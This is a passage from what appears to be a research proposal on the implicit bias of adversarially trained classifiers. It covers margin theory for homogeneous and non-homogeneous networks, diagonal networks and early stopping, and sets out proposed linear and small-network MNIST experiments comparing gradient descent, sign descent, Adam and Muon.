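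Their algorithm applies one shared perturbation to every example in a batch. With large batches, the penalty therefore falls mainly on the average input gradient, in which the contributions of different examples can cancel. Adversarial training normally attacks each example separately. Repeating the expansion for separate attacks gives the middle term above at any batch size. For K sign steps of size α from the clean input, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the penalty becomes

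$$\min(K\alpha,\varepsilon)\;\mathbb E\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1 ,$$

provided ε is small and no gradient entry changes sign during the attack. Attack steps beyond ε/α then have no first-order effect. The next result to prove is an error bound for this version. The existing proof requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, and the ℓ1 norm has kinks.

This approach suits the early and middle parts of training better than the limit, because the error bound holds over a fixed time, while the margin theorems require training time to go to infinity. Gu and Guo also prove convergence to a unique stationary distribution, but they assume a force that pulls large weights back, as weight decay does, and the margin theorems exclude such a force.

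Sabelli's equations avoid the small-step assumption by letting the dimension grow. In linear regression under ℓ2 attacks, K steps of size α along the normalised gradient have the same effect as an exact attack of radius min(Kα, ε), so the equations already cover these multi-step attacks. Observing any other effect of K requires a nonlinear model, where the gradient can change direction during the attack.

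### Extending the margin results beyond homogeneous networks

For a homogeneous network of degree M, w·∇f = Mf. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* allows this identity to fail by an amount that grows more slowly than ‖w‖ᴹ. Networks with biases, residual connections or smooth activations such as GELU qualify, but normalisation layers and softmax attention do not. As the weights grow, such a network approaches a homogeneous one,

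$$f_H(w;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(rw;x)}{r^M}.$$

For example, in w₂ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂, b₂ grows more slowly than the first term, so it disappears from f_H. The paper proves that a corrected version of the margin keeps growing and the weights converge in direction in standard training by gradient flow. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient scales regularly, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for f_H.

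The first two conclusions, neither of which requires a smooth score, should extend to adversarial training with an exact attack. An example's robust score equals the network's score at the worst perturbed input, and where the robust score is differentiable, its gradient equals the gradient of the network's score at that input. So if the bound on the identity's error holds for the network at every allowed perturbed input, it also holds for the robust score. The qualifying networks meet this condition because the inputs stay bounded.

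The KKT result does not directly extend to adversarial training because, even if the network is smooth, the robust score can be non-differentiable where two perturbations tie for worst. A manageable next step would be to prove an extension under the assumption that, in the limit, each of the hardest examples has only one worst perturbation. The finite-step theorem is harder to extend because it requires the score to be twice differentiable.

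Even a complete extension might not cover ordinary training runs. For a homogeneous network, the margin argument applies once the summed exponential loss is below 1. For the small network with b₂, the theorem requires this loss to be below e^(−‖w‖), which is 0.000045 when ‖w‖ = 10. Because the scores grow like ‖w‖², the loss eventually falls below this threshold if the margin stays positive, but training may stop long before then.

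### Proving global optimality for diagonal networks

To prove their conjecture that adversarially trained diagonal networks reach the robust classifier of smallest ℓ1 norm, Tsilivis and colleagues suggest extending techniques that Moroshko and colleagues developed in 2020 for standard training. The formula for the weights suggests a short argument. If every parameter starts at a > 0, gradient flow gives

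$$w_j(t)=2a^2\sinh\big(4z_j(t)\big),\qquad z(t)=-\int_0^t \nabla_w R\big(w(\tau)\big)\,d\tau ,$$

where R is the robust exponential loss and ∇R stands for a subgradient at kinks.

For large weights, sinh is nearly exponential. Coordinates of w that stay nonzero in the limiting direction must therefore have nearly equal values of |zⱼ|, and no other coordinate can have a larger value. After rescaling, z is a subgradient of ‖w‖₁ at the limiting direction. It is also a sum of perturbed training examples, each multiplied by its label and loss weight, and the hardest examples come to dominate this sum. Together, these facts are the KKT conditions for minimising ‖w‖₁ over robust classifiers. That problem is convex, so any KKT point is a global solution.

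The argument also requires the loss to tend to zero and the weights to converge in direction. On robustly separable data, the loss should tend to zero because R is convex in w, so this flow eventually makes R at least as low as the loss of any fixed classifier. Convergence in direction follows from Lyu and Zhu's theorem. A full proof would need to check that these steps hold at the kinks and then extend the argument to finite step sizes.

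Deeper networks may have many KKT points with different margins. Vardi and colleagues avoided this problem in standard training by proving that every KKT point had the property they were studying. Researchers could try the same approach for adversarial training on the same nearly orthogonal data. The constraints guarantee that every KKT point withstands perturbations up to the training radius ε, so the question is how much larger a perturbation every KKT point withstands.

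### Describing the solution when training stops

In standard training, Lyu and Li show that gradient flow and gradient descent pass through an approximate KKT point after a finite time. For adversarially trained linear classifiers, a finite-time bound on the direction follows from the margin argument. Starting from zero with an exact attack and the summed exponential loss, gradient flow satisfies minᵢ sᵢ ≥ γ‖w‖₂ − log n, where sᵢ is the robust score of example i. A classifier whose robust margin is within a fraction q of the maximum has a cosine of at least 1 − q with the best direction u. Therefore

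$$\cos\angle(w,u)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\log n}{\gamma\|w\|_2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the bound guarantees a cosine of 0.99 (an angle of about 8°) only when γ‖w‖₂ reaches about 691, where the robust loss is at most 10⁻²⁹⁷. Losses in practical runs are far larger, and at those losses the bound is almost useless.

A better description might compare w with the classifier that has the lowest robust loss among all those of the same length. The two have the same direction at the start of training from zero and again in the limit. A proof would need to show that they stay close in between. Scetbon and Dohmatob's comparison of early-stopped gradient descent with ridge regression could serve as a model, although their training involves no attacker. The proof is hard because the attack's kinks can change which weights are active along each path, and these changes may happen at different times on the two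 paths.

In the sinh formula for diagonal networks, sinh is nearly linear while the weights are small compared with a², so w ≈ 8a²z, as in an ordinary linear model trained with a different step size. The preference for a small ℓ1 norm appears only once the weights are much larger than a². A finite-time theorem should therefore include the starting scale as well as the loss.

### A linear experiment with a known answer

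Linear models allow a direct test because a convex solver can find each optimiser's predicted limit. Suitable data are the two points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), followed by random separable sets of, say, 50 examples in 100 dimensions. For ℓ∞ attacks, the procedure is:

1. Find the largest separable radius by maximising the smallest score y w·x subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, which is a linear program.
2. At zero, a quarter, a half and three quarters of that radius, minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for all i. The solution is the predicted limit of gradient descent. For coordinate descent and sign descent, minimise ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖∞ instead.
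3. Train from zero with the exact attack. Record the angles to the predicted robust direction, to the standard maximum-margin direction and to the classifier of the same length with the lowest robust loss.
4. Repeat with an attack that leaves a random tenth of the coordinates unperturbed, and compare the loss of robust margin with the bound γ − κ.

For coordinate descent and sign descent, the second step may have several solutions, in which case the comparison should use margins rather than angles. The largest radius is a useful check because all the optimisers should converge to the same direction there.

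The trend in the angle matters more than its final value. On the two points with ε = 0.25, the robust and standard directions are 26.6° apart. After a million steps of size 1, gradient descent is still about 11.7° from the robust direction and 14.9° from the standard one. Dividing each gradient by the current loss reaches later stages of training in fewer steps, provided the program computes losses as logarithms so that they don't round to zero. This rescaling changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. With finite steps it can change the path too, so each run should be repeated with half the step size.

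If the angle to the robust direction keeps shrinking in every run with an exact attack, the implementation agrees with the theory. If it doesn't, the likely cause is the step size or a programming error, since theorems cover gradient descent in this setting. If the trained classifier stays close to the lowest-loss classifier of the same length, that would support the proposed description of early-stopped runs.

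### Small networks at the same robust loss

Experiments on adversarially trained networks could take much of their design from published proposals and experiments for standard training. *Position* (2026) suggests tracking the normalised margin and the classifier's alignment with the maximum-margin direction after training error reaches zero. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* trained two-layer networks on 2,048 MNIST digits to a loss of 10⁻⁸ with several optimisers and ten seeds. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, sign descent with momentum and Adam the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest margin in a norm based on the weight matrices' largest singular values. These results agree with the steepest-descent theorem in *Flavors of Margin*. Repeating the experiment with adversarial training would show whether the same pattern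 appears in the robust margin.

A first experiment could train two-layer ReLU networks without biases to separate 2s from 7s, using the same 1,000 MNIST images at every step. The networks would be trained with gradient descent, sign descent, Adam and Muon, all without weight decay. Each optimiser would be run at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the same ten sets of small starting weights. Training can use PGD with ten steps of size ε/5, as Tsilivis and colleagues did.

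The comparison requires testing every network with the same stronger attack, such as PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts, and with perturbations found against the other networks. One would save each network's weights when its average robust loss under this attack first reaches 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on. Losses below 10⁻³ matter most, because the summed loss over 1,000 images is then below 1.

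At each level, the measurements are the lowest robust training score, the weight norms, the robust margin in each optimiser's norm, test accuracy at all four radii, and the share of test images that two networks label differently, with and without an attack. Weight norms alone can mislead because networks that compute the same function can have different norms. For example, a ReLU unit with input weight 2 and output weight 0.5 computes the same function as one with both weights equal to 1, but its squared weight norm is 4.25 instead of 2.

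| Hypothesis | Supporting outcome | Contrary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each optimiser favours its own robust margin | Each has the largest margin in its own norm, at every low loss | One optimiser leads in every norm, or the order changes with the seed |
| The optimiser changes the learned function | Networks from different optimisers disagree more than networks from different seeds, even as the loss falls | Disagreement is no larger than between seeds, or disappears as the loss falls |
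| Attacks during training strengthen the optimiser's effect | At a fixed test radius, the accuracy gap between optimisers grows with the training radius | The gap depends only on the test radius |
| Late implicit bias causes robust overfitting | With robust training error at zero, robust test accuracy falls under one optimiser but not another | Accuracy falls equally under all, or only before training error reaches zero |

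Differences should be computed within each seed before averaging. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, ten seeds give a standard error of about 0.6 points and three seeds about 1.2.

### What could distort the comparison

Attack error can make a fragile network look robust, and it may affect one optimiser more than another. If doubling the number of attack steps changes which optimiser appears more robust, the attack is too weak for the comparison. For small ReLU networks, an exact solver can find the worst score for a sample of images by searching over which units are switched on. The gap between that score and the one PGD finds measures the attack's error.

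The experiment should use the largest learning rate at which each optimiser trains stably, chosen without looking at test images, because tuning the rates for the best test accuracy would build the desired outcome into the experiment. It should then repeat every run at half and a quarter of that rate. If changing the rate affects robustness as much as changing the optimiser does, the result is only weak evidence about the optimiser's geometry. Momentum needs a separate check, because Adam and Muon use it and so differ from gradient descent in more than the norm of their steps.

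Early stopping introduces a similar problem, because picking each run's best epoch selects for test accuracy and may compare networks at very different training losses. Matching the average loss removes most of that difference. But with 1,000 images and an average exponential loss of 0.001, one network could have a robust score of 6.9 on every image, while another had 0.1 on one image and about 9.3 on the rest. Their lowest scores would differ by a factor of 69. The comparison therefore needs a second version that matches networks on their lowest robust score, and a claim about implicit bias should hold in both versions.
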